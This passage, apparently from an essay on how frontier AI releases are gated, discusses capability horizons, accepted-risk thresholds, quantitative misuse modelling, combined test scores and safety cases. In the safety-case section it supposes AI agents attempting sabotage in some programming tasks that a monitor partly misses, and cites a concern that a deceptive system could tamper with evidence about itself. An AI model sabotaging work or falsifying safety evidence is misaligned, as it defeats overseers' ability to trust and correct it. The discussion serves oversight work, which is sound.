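In 2026 METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. METR could still have shown that the model exceeded a gate set at 10 hours, but not that it fell below one set at 40 hours. Like OpenAI's top capability level, a continuous scale can therefore fail to distinguish between models beyond a certain point.

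### The probability of harm

A more direct gate would limit the expected harm itself, as NASA limits the chance of losing a crew. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that companies first decide how likely and how severe a harm they will accept, and then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level. They thought companies should still base decisions mainly on these capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk were not yet reliable enough.

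The acceptable level of risk explains why a capability threshold is set where it is, and testers can check for the capability without estimating the chance of a catastrophe each time. If a company says it accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, critics can also dispute that number. They can't do this with a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk, because it doesn't specify how much risk the company accepts.

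Researchers have since tried to improve the estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in 2025 by the French non-profit SaferAI, divides cyberattacks into steps and uses experts, along with AI models that imitate experts, to estimate how a given benchmark score would change the chance of success and the damage. A simulation then combines the estimates and carries their uncertainty through to the result.

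As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 100 groups each attempt two attacks a year, 1 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If each of the four numbers could be wrong by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 9, so it could range from $11 million to $900 million. If the experts made all four errors in the same direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81. Such an estimate alone could hardly determine whether a system passes a gate with a cutoff of $300 million.

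The calculation is more useful for comparing two versions of the same release. If a filter halves the success rate, it halves the expected loss whatever the other three numbers are. The developer can also use the breakdown to see which measurement would reduce the uncertainty most.

### Combining scores with fixed limits

Developers of ordinary AI products already have plenty of test results and need a way to combine them. A 2026 design for an "LLM readiness harness", which tests applications built on large language models before release, uses a weighted score together with a hard policy limit. Despite its name, this hybrid gate has no scale resembling the nine ordered readiness levels.

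An example shows why the fixed limit is necessary. Suppose a customer-service system completes 96 per cent of its tasks, gets 92 per cent of its facts right, answers on time in 90 per cent of cases and follows company policy in 80 per cent. With weights of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.20, its score is 0.909, so it would pass a gate at 0.90 even though it breaks policy in one case out of five. A separate requirement of 99 per cent compliance would stop it, however fast it answered. The developer would still need at least 299 trials to show that a system meets that requirement, as with any 1 per cent limit on failures.

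This works less well for catastrophic misuse, because the developer can't run 299 realistic bioweapon attacks and count the successes.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. It can include evidence that doesn't fit on a common scale. The UK Ministry of Defence has long required its contractors to provide one. The developer starts with a specific claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with tests, analysis or operating experience. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer can make for AI: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider the model safe.

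Numbers still matter in the argument. Suppose a company wants to use AI agents for a million programming tasks a year, the agents attempt sabotage once in 10,000 tasks, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of the attempts. The monitor would miss about five attempts a year. The company might show that a separate review of critical code would stop those five from doing serious harm. If use grew to ten million tasks a year, the monitor would miss about 50, and the company would have to make its case again, even though the model, and therefore its capability level, had not changed.

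The person who writes a safety case usually wants to conclude that the system is safe, which is the method's weakness. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed from the start that the Nimrod, which had flown for more than 30 years, was safe.

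Anthropic points out in its policy that AI adds a further difficulty, because a deceptive system could tamper with the evidence about itself once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety case. Anthropic's conditions for the industry resemble safety cases because they require strong arguments but don't specify the tests. The company concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and recommends that third parties decide which arguments are adequate.
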